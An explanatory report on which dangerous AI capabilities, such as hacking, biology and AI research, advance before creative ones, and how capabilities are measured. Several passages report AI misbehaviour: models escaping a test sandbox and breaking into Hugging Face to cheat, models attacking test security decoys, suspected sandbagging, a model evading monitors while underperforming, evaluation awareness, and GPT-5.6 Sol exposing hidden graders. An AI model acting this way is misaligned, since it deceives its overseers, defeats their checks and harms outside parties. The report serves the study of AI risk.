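# Which dangerous capabilities advance first in AI systems, compared with creative and other capabilities

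## What makes an AI capability dangerous?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, which can write software, do mathematics, draft short stories and answer questions about chemistry. These abilities improve at different rates. A new version of a model may be much better than the old one at finding security flaws but hardly any better at writing fiction. People who study AI call this unevenness jaggedness, and the levels of a model's various abilities make up its capability profile. Only a few of these abilities could help someone kill large numbers of people or cripple a country's computers. The order in which those dangerous abilities arrive, compared with creative and everyday ones, matters to anyone preparing for them, because safeguards take time and money and nobody can build them all at once.

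### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a system can do when it is well prompted and equipped, whether or not it normally does it. Its propensity is what it tends to do, and the two can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes how the company prepared GPT-6 Astra for release, gives an example. Astra was a better hacker than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it managed to run code of its own choosing much more often than Sol did. OpenAI then added decoys to the hardest tasks from a hacking test, to see whether a model would attack the security systems around the test instead of solving its task. With the usual safeguards off, Sol went for the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

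It is less clear how much weight that zero deserves. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release. It warned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh such a result against signs that the model recognises when it is being tested.

Propensity can also distort the measurement of capability. A model may hold back in a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and its score then understates what it can do. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi suspected sandbagging in the biology results of Astra's successor, because OpenAI's own tests suggested very little progress while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. His explanation is a guess from conflicting results, but it is a good reason to treat a low score as the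 minimum a model can do.

An AI system can do harm by giving skilled help to a user with a harmful aim, or by carrying out harmful steps itself, perhaps without anyone having wanted them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. Because models can do harm in both ways, OpenAI built separate protections for Astra against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model.

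### The obstacle that a capability removes

A dangerous AI capability is one that removes or weakens a real obstacle to severe harm, which many impressive skills do not do. Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, proposed a test for this in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (August 2026). Musheno counts a skill as dangerous once it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The danger is significant if the skill lets more people cause the harm, or makes the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to hide.

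The definition requires a comparison, because AI can't remove an obstacle that a search engine has already removed. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. Its size depends on which tools are used as the baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines the company's danger levels, sets the baseline for biology at unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The same model will show less uplift in a trial that gives its control group today's internet, because that baseline is harder to beat.

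OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets a lower threshold. It looks for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion, and counts only the damage that would remain after society had reacted. Even if AI made fraud much easier and caused a great deal of harm, for instance, the total might stay below this threshold because early losses could push banks to improve their fraud detection, perhaps with the same kind of AI.

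### Ladders and gates

Musheno described the distance to harm as a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything the actor can use to get there, such as expertise, money, materials, staff, laboratories, legal authority and an audience. Almost every actor already has some of these. AI adds rungs by supplying information, writing code, planning or troubleshooting, and the important measure is how many rungs are still missing. The height of a gate reflects only difficulty, so a modest harm may be harder to achieve than a catastrophic one.

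Take one model and place it beside three actors who all want a biological weapon.

A model can add a great deal to the knowledge of a novice who has a general education but no laboratory experience. In one study that CSIS cited, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But when 153 participants tried multistage work in a laboratory, in a trial with models from mid-2025, AI had no significant effect on whether they completed it. AI had brought novices closer to being able to do the work, but not close enough, at least with the models of that date.

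AI can help trained experts, who already have laboratory skills and equipment, create viruses that did not exist before. In 2026 researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised nearly 300, of which 16 worked. The project needed specialists, specially tuned models, DNA synthesis and long screening, so a beginner would not have succeeded with the same software.

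A state weapons programme already has buildings, money and people, so step-by-step advice on a known weapon would add little. A middling programme lacks the very best scientists, and recruiting them would put its secrecy at some risk. Karnofsky thought AI might fill this gap. He worried about a level of AI capability that would let several moderately resourced states match what a well-funded team of top experts could have done in 2023.

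So the same score on the same biology test means three different things depending on who is using the model, and nobody can judge from it how dangerous the model is without specifying the user. The ladder analogy has limits. Nobody has a unit for the height of a ladder, and one rung can't replace another. For example, no amount of advice on uranium enrichment gives a person centrifuges. The analogy also fits best when a human does the climbing, but in hacking, as Musheno noted, the model can now climb most of the ladder by itself.

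### Where the list of dangers came from

The usual list of dangerous capabilities has five entries: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, autonomy (including a system's ability to copy itself and keep itself running), and the automation of AI research. After ChatGPT launched in late 2022, several groups began in 2023 to write tests for dangerous capabilities. Between late 2023 and mid-2024, the leading companies published voluntary policies that tied such capabilities to promised precautions. The early tests were fairly easy. They might check whether a model could answer questions about chemical and biological weapons, which is much easier than guiding an amateur through making one. Models' failures on these tests were enough to reassure, but a pass would have shown very little about whether a model was dangerous.

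Karnofsky noted that the companies had not explained how they chose their danger points, though he did not mean this as a criticism: waiting for thorough research could have taken years. His own paper of December 2024 proposed six "tripwires", capabilities that should trigger strong precautions agreed in advance:

- advising a non-expert through the production and release of a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
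- lifting moderately resourced state weapons programmes to far more damaging weapons;
- making professional persuasion dramatically cheaper for each person persuaded;
- raising a moderately resourced state's hacking operations to the level of the top intelligence services;
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws;
- automating AI research, or dramatically accelerating it.

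Karnofsky called his list of tripwires a sketch, and it rests more on conversations with company teams, government institutes and subject experts than on published analysis. He also disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI. The list has no separate tripwire for self-replication. He treated AI research as the main marker for autonomy, partly because developers were especially likely to push their models towards it.

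Persuasion's status as a dangerous capability has been the least settled. OpenAI's original framework set a top danger level for it, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* as content strong enough to "convince almost anyone to take action" on certain beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its usage rules and misuse investigations, arguing that the category did not fit the framework's criteria for severe harm. Thezvi found this argument entirely unconvincing. He also reported that o3, an OpenAI model, recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a subject of research.

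The dispute matters for creative skills because the same skill can be both creative and dangerous. A video model that can generate a scene between two fictional characters can also generate one of a finance minister announcing that the banks will close tomorrow. It removes the need for a studio, a crew and an actor who looks like the minister. But political influence still requires an audience and a place on the platforms where people will see the video, as Musheno observed of propaganda. Whether forged video counts as a dangerous capability depends mostly on how much harm the definition requires. It easily passes Musheno's test in some settings, but might well fail OpenAI's.

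### From categories to thresholds

A category such as "hacking" is too broad to act on, so developers set thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI starts with a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It tracks the capability closely if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Staff then write the threshold and choose tests that should indicate when a model is near it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends safeguards. The company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

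There are two levels. OpenAI describes High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical capability as one that "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical needs them during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. For each tracked category the wording is more specific:

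| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the making of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
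| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very able mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Automates AI research fully, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI defines High differently across categories. In biology, it concerns what a beginner can do with help. In cybersecurity, it depends largely on automation, so a model that made professional hackers much faster without replacing them might not reach it. In the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critic was moderately worried about the thresholds, most of all the one for cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is also the only category in which High requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, because OpenAI thinks a skilled hacking model might get past the monitoring needed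 to control every other danger. OpenAI has not yet set levels for self-replication, which it lists among the subjects that need more research first.

These definitions may change. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but it still used both levels in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* of 17 November 2026. Google DeepMind's counterparts are the "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic's are the dangerous capabilities in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the three companies' levels have no common scale. Karnofsky found that the 2024 versions of the Google DeepMind and Anthropic documents expressed much the same concern about biology in different words. One described help for a non-expert, and the other described a substantial rise in the risk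 of deliberate catastrophe.

### Four meanings of "first"

Saying that one danger came first can mean that it was the first to reach a warning level. When that happens depends on how low the developer set the level and how cautiously it reads the evidence. For example, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it had judged only that the model might be Critical in hacking.

Advancing first can also mean having the highest danger level today. By that measure, hacking was ahead at OpenAI in November 2026. According to thezvi's account of the company's safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in both biology and self-improvement. A capability may reach its lower danger threshold early and then stay at that level for years while another overtakes it.

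A third meaning of "advance first" is to grow fastest. The fastest-growing capability may still be weak, since it can double every few months from a very low start. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has found that the length of the hacking tasks models complete alone is growing at about that rate. Comparing this with growth in biology or painting requires a unit that fits both hacking and the other field.

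The last meaning is the first real harm. Harm requires more than capability, because a person or system also has to act and the defences have to fail. The Hugging Face break-in was real harm in this sense, though it came nowhere near thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The choice of meaning can determine the answer before anyone examines a model. Persuasion cannot reach a warning level at OpenAI, however persuasive the models become, because the company no longer sets a warning level for persuasion. Its framework also sets no levels for painting, music or fiction. Dangerous and creative abilities can therefore be compared only by growth or real harm, and by growth only where somebody has found a way to measure both abilities.

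## How can painting, coding and hacking be measured on comparable scales?

A computer program can mark most tests of coding and hacking, because it can detect whether software passes its checks or an attacker gets into a machine. Nobody can mark a painting that way, so researchers ask people which of two pictures they prefer. The results are in different units, so "20% better" means something different for each method. Researchers mostly use five measures: accuracy against an expert baseline, time horizon, preference ratings, composite indices and uplift trials.

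### Accuracy against an expert baseline

The simplest measure is the share of tasks that a model gets right, compared with the expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same test. The baseline matters because 100% is often the wrong target. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, reports that people complete only about 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test in which a model operates an ordinary computer. A model that scores 60% is therefore closer to human performance than it appears. Guessing can also inflate scores. A model that knows nothing will get about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a score of 50% is only a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

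Accuracy can show which of two models is better at a test, and roughly when models overtook the specialists. But it is a poor guide to which capability is improving faster. If many questions on a test are of similar difficulty, a small advance in ability can add ten percentage points, while the same gain on another test might take years. Accuracy also can't be measured without right answers, which rules out most painting and fiction.

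The result also depends on which humans a model is compared with. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code, so a model could easily do better than the contractors but worse than the maintainers.

### Time horizon

Kwa and colleagues proposed measuring a model by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. The time the model takes, which is usually several times shorter, does not affect the horizon.

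METR began with 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. The shortest took a person a few seconds (picking out a certain kind of file from a list of four), and a typical long one took eight hours (making a program that simulates financial trades run much faster). METR paid skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt most of the tasks. It took the geometric mean of their successful times, a kind of average that one very slow person cannot distort much, as the length of the task. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to the results:

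success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log2(h / t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b is the slope of the curve. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the formula gives a 50% chance of success. Each doubling of the task's length divides the model's odds of success by e to the power b, so a model with a large b gets worse quickly as tasks grow longer.

Late-2025 figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 serve here only as an illustration. On METR's old set of tasks, its horizon was 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so b · log2(289/27) = ln 4. This gives b = 1.386/3.42, or about 0.41. With that slope, the formula predicts success on about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

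The slope can change which model seems to be ahead. METR's announcement, shared on the forum LessWrong as *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, compared Claude Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a much shorter 50% horizon (173 minutes) but a slightly longer 80% horizon (32 minutes). An attacker who can retry many times might care more about the 50% figure, but even 80% reliability is too low for work that a single error would ruin.

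These numbers are less exact than they look. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR, also cautioned that the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon because both come from the same curve, so the calculation above reproduces METR's curve without checking it. Success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

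Very different tasks can be compared by how long they take people to complete, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) lists this among the measure's advantages. But the comparison only works where tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR checked this in several domains in 2025, and it held fairly well for software and competition mathematics.

For video, METR could use only the length of the clips, which predicted very little about whether models would succeed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on clips of under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, its 50% horizon would be more than 1,000 minutes of video, which is not a very useful description of its ability. METR left a test out of its main analysis if, for more than half the models, b was below 0.25, meaning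 that doubling the length divided the odds of success by less than 1.28.

Painting would probably fail this check. An image model can produce an elaborate oil portrait, which might take a painter weeks, about as easily as a pencil sketch, and neither can be automatically marked as a pass or fail. A calculated "painting horizon" of 40 hours would therefore not mean much.

Even in software, the same proportional increase in time horizon is a larger gain in ability at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute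 that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result makes it risky to compare doubling times for two abilities at very different stages.

### Preference ratings

For images and prose, researchers usually show people two works made from the same instructions and ask which is better. A statistical method then turns thousands of such votes into a rating for each model, much as chess organisations turn the results of games into Elo ratings. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its chance of winning a comparison is:

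win probability = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points wins about 64% of comparisons, a lead of 200 about 76% and a lead of 400 about 91%.

Only the differences between ratings matter. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction, so the scale has no natural zero and no point that represents human skill. The best image model could gain 300 points in a year, and its rating still wouldn't show whether it paints as well as a first-year student or a master. Researchers can fix this by including human work in the same blind comparisons, so that the artists get ratings too.

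The result will still depend on who made the human pictures and who votes. Casual users may well prefer a glossy picture that an art director would reject. Voters also judge one pair at a time, so a model could keep winning with good stories that all have the same plot.

Converting these points into time horizons would be misleading, even though both formulas describe the same S-shaped curve. With a slope of 0.41, doubling a model's horizon raises its odds of completing a given task by the same factor as a 70-point lead raises its odds of winning a vote. But winning a vote only requires beating a rival, which a model can do when both pictures are bad. The size of a point also depends on how much voters agree. If they agree more about pictures than about stories, the same improvement in quality will earn more points for pictures.

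### Composite indices

A single test covers only a narrow range of ability, because strong models get nearly everything right on an easy test and weak models get nothing right on a hard one. Composite indices therefore combine many tests. The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method behind it.

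If students sit different exams but enough of them take more than one, a teacher can work out which exams were harder and then compare students who never sat the same one. Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models, 38 tests and 1,324 scores. Their program gives every model a capability number and every test a difficulty number and a slope, then adjusts them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The idea comes from item response theory, a set of methods for designing human exams, which *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) had already applied to AI.

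The units of such an index are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old and fairly easy language test. On that scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and they suggested measuring progress in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". The published index uses the same method with rescaled numbers. Such an index is good for judging whether AI as a whole is speeding up, because it can track models for years after any single test has stopped being useful.

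A single capability index is a bad way to determine which abilities come first. The method assumes that one number can capture a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues wrote is "of course not the case". Two models could have the same score even if one is excellent at hacking but poor with photographs and the other is the reverse. The index could also rise while one of the skills it includes didn't improve, and it provides no information about skills its tests don't cover.

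The index's prediction errors are more useful here than the index itself, because they show whether a skill is ahead of or behind a model's general level, and they can be compared across coding and image tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than expected from its index score. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, several Claude models did worse than expected and Google's Gemini models did better.

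### Uplift trials

An uplift trial tests people instead of a model working alone. Researchers randomly assign participants to do a task either with an AI system or with only the tools they would otherwise have. They then compare the groups' success rates, quality of work or completion times. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated than those who don't. The method can cover painting, coding and virology, as long as somebody can judge the result.

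When researchers report uplift as a ratio, a result from biology is hard to compare with one from coding unless both studies also give the success rate without AI. The biology study that CSIS cited, for example, reported 4.7 times the odds of success with AI, not 4.7 times the probability. If 10% of the people with only the internet had succeeded, that would mean a success rate of about 34% with AI, but if 50% had succeeded, it would mean about 82%.

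Trials are expensive, and they take so long that the models in them are often out of date when the results appear. Asking users how much AI helps them is much quicker, but it can't replace a trial. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which was reviewing the company's internal data, treated the answers as very weak evidence. The employees had put little effort into them, and one person's speed-up does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

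A time horizon can't replace a trial either. METR's note on limitations points out that converting a time horizon into a research speed-up would require measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the work by hand.

### What distorts the scores

A test is saturated when the top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. METR warns on its time horizons page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used until autumn 2026. Only 31 of those 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the length of the other 26.

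When a test is saturated, an ability that is still improving quickly appears to have stopped. A test that is far too hard shows no progress for years and then a sudden rise. Comparing a saturated coding test with a new hacking test could therefore suggest that hacking was overtaking coding, even if both were improving at the same rate.

In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs by hand (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Scoring by hand makes measuring AI research more like measuring art, including the problem of whose judgement to trust.

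**Leaked and faulty questions.** If test questions leak into a model's training data, the model may remember the answers instead of working them out. Other questions are faulty, with confusing instructions or a marking program that makes mistakes. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it added 73, removed 15 and changed 53. The estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used mostly the same models. A difference of that size between two domains could come entirely from the choice of tasks.

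**Tools and budget.** Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. METR ran five models on the same tasks with two software set-ups. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes with the old set-up to 164 with the new one, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. These differences were within the horizons' margins of error, but a closer comparison of task scores confirmed that GPT-4o and o3 did better with the old set-up.

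Scores also depend on token limits and on the testers' effort. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and a model that runs out of them will fail a task it might have finished. If a company spends weeks getting the best out of a model on hacking and only an afternoon on poetry, part of the gap between the scores will reflect that difference in effort.

**Cheating.** In June 2025 METR reported increasingly clear cases of models trying to cheat on its tasks to get impossibly high scores. It now uses software and human reviewers to look for suspicious runs, and rescores them where necessary. Cheating is worst where a program does the marking, because a model can sometimes pass the program's checks without doing the task. It is therefore more likely to inflate scores for coding and hacking than for painting.

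A model may detect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. These figures include only awareness that appeared in the model's written reasoning.

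Awareness alone does not show that Astra held back. But when OpenAI told it to do badly on tests, Astra could do so without setting off the monitors meant to catch this. This is more worrying for dangerous capabilities than for painting, because a model can avoid restrictions if it scores low on a dangerous capability.

Refusals complicate the same tests, because models often decline questions about dangerous biology and so would appear to know less than they do. OpenAI counts these refusals as successes to get a cautious upper limit. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* suggests that this adjustment may have produced the few large jumps in the model's results. Fiction tests have no similar adjustment, and part of a sudden rise in a biology score may come from a change in how often the model refuses.

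Even a clean test may overstate a model's ability. METR pointed out that tests consist mostly of tasks that are easy to run and mark, and that developers can easily train models on such tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argued that the resulting gap between test results and real work is large and growing. In OpenAI's data on its own staff's work, he found that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. He compared measurements of real work with projections from a different set of tasks, so his finding does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But it suggests that assuming a doubling time measured on tests also holds at work is unsafe.

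### Which comparisons of speed are sound

Doubling times are the best way to compare the growth of coding, mathematics and hacking. A comparison between two of these domains only works if task length predicts difficulty in both, and the testers should use similar models, dates and budgets. Nguyen and Fithian's findings suggest that the two time horizons should also be of similar length. Because the choice of tasks alone can change a doubling time by a fifth, a small difference between doubling times is weak evidence that one domain is advancing faster.

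A capability with a short time horizon can still improve quickly. In METR's 2025 comparison, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, but they doubled about as fast. METR put computer use about two years behind software.

Nobody can fairly compare a gain of 100 rating points a year in images with a doubling every few months in hacking, or a gain of ten percentage points on one test with the same gain on another. The companies' danger levels can't be fairly compared across domains either. Uplift can be compared only if the trials recruited people with similar experience, gave the control groups similar tools and defined success similarly.

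If human artists take part in the blind comparisons and human specialists take the hacking tests, researchers can compare when models first matched a typical professional in painting and in hacking, and how many months apart those dates were. The answer depends on what counts as a typical professional, and it shows which capability arrived first, not which improved faster. Researchers can use careful testing to determine whether hacking is improving faster than coding, but they can't determine whether it is improving faster than painting with the measures available in late 2026.

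## What are current systems good and bad at?

In late November 2026, the strongest general-purpose models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first of 74 models, with 65 points on an index of many tests (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). It ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60 points (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

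The abilities behind these totals are very uneven. In September 2026, a model solved nearly every problem on one of the hardest mathematics tests. In November, METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

### Scores across the main domains

Most published scores come from the models' developers. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* both reported Anthropic's comparison of its new models with rivals. Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2, but with looser safeguards for vetted users. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reported OpenAI's results for its November models. The figures for the September model come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6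 Astra*, and from The Next Web (2026).

Outsiders ran a few of the tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, tested GPT-6 Astra on the foundation's own puzzles, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

| Domain | Test | Latest score | Human reference | Date | Source |
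|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | FrontierCode 2.0: is a change good enough to merge into a real project? | 49.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 | None given | Nov 2026 | Franzen |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra | None given | Sept 2026 | The Next Web |
| Scientific work | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6%, Claude Mythos 5.2 | None given | Nov 2026 | Hindustan Times |
| Factual reliability | AA-Omniscience: how often does a model guess when it doesn't know? | 59%, GPT-6.2 Astra (lower is better) | None given | Nov 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
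| Computer use | OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6%, GPT-6 Astra | About 72% on the original OSWorld | Sept 2026 | *GPT-6 Astra* |
| Office workflows | AutomationBench | 53.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon | None given | Nov 2026 | Franzen |
| Spreadsheets and reports | AA-AnalystAgent | 62.5% right on all five attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra | None given | Nov 2026 | IBTimes UK |
| Real office work | Epoch AI's own tasks | None of six models met the standard | Epoch's standard for employees | Late 2026 | Hong |
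| Novel puzzles | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, depending on the set-up | Astra needed fewer actions than people on 96% of levels | Sept 2026 | Live Science |
| Physical tasks | RoboDojo: control of a simulated two-armed robot | 64.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 | None given | Nov 2026 | Hindustan Times |

Few of these tests have a human score, so most rows can't show how close a model is to a skilled person. Even the match between models and humans in computer use is uncertain, because the human score comes from the older version of OSWorld.

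The two puzzle scores show how much a model's result can depend on the software used to run it. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a model works out what to do in unfamiliar, abstract environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the neutral software that the foundation uses to compare companies, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features. The foundation cautioned that its closed, predictable puzzles lack the open-endedness of the real world, so even the higher score does not prove general intelligence.

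Effort settings also affect coding comparisons. Franzen noted that Fable 5.2 ran FrontierCode at its second-highest effort level and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium, so part of Fable's lead (49.1% to 41.1%) may come from the difference in effort. But more effort does not always help, since Fable scored lower at its maximum setting, which cost $44.70 per task, than at the setting just below it.

On science benchmarks, differences of a few points mean little. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% in OpenAI's launch figures and 68.1% in Anthropic's later comparison, on what appears to be the same science workflow test. Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench-Science itself in November and found OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. Anthropic had led in the figures published in September and early November for the older Astra and Mythos 5.2.

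A model with broad factual knowledge can still be bad at admitting when it doesn't know something. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Fable 5.2 for factual knowledge in Artificial Analysis' tests, but when it didn't know an answer, it guessed 59% of the time.

Test results and experience conflict most in office work. In one AA-AnalystAgent task, a model must use expenditure reports to work out how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. Astra answered 62.5% of such questions correctly on all five attempts, which is a demanding test. Yet neither Astra nor Fable did Epoch's work as well as Epoch requires of its employees.

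According to METR's notes on its time horizons, tests give a model a complete, well-specified task, while most jobs depend on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and other people. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of a program marking it. In METR's November update, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

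Physical skill is improving from a low level. Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% on RoboDojo, and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's claim that the new model also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. In a company video, the model controlled real robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. Because the company chose what to show, the video demonstrates that the model can do these tasks at least once, but not how often it fails.

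### The rise of coding and mathematics

The longest record for coding is METR's series of time horizons. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. On METR's older set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon was about 137 minutes.

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent horizon estimates by up to a fifth. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, the most METR's tasks could then measure. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is slightly more than eight doublings in about three years, or one every four and a half months.

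The pace seems to have increased. METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete had doubled every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. Its January 2026 table put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, before the correction.

The time horizons of later models have been harder to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade its final answer. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's account before publication.

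Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers.

Scores have also risen on coding tests with shorter records. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI's score rose from 37.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 57.9% with GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierSWE v2, Anthropic's rose from 56.3% with Fable 5.1 to 69.9% with Fable 5.2.

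Anthropic also had Fable 5.2 build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 helper agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, with disk and network drivers and a login screen. This is a single success reported by Anthropic itself, so it shows how large a project the model can finish but not how often it succeeds.

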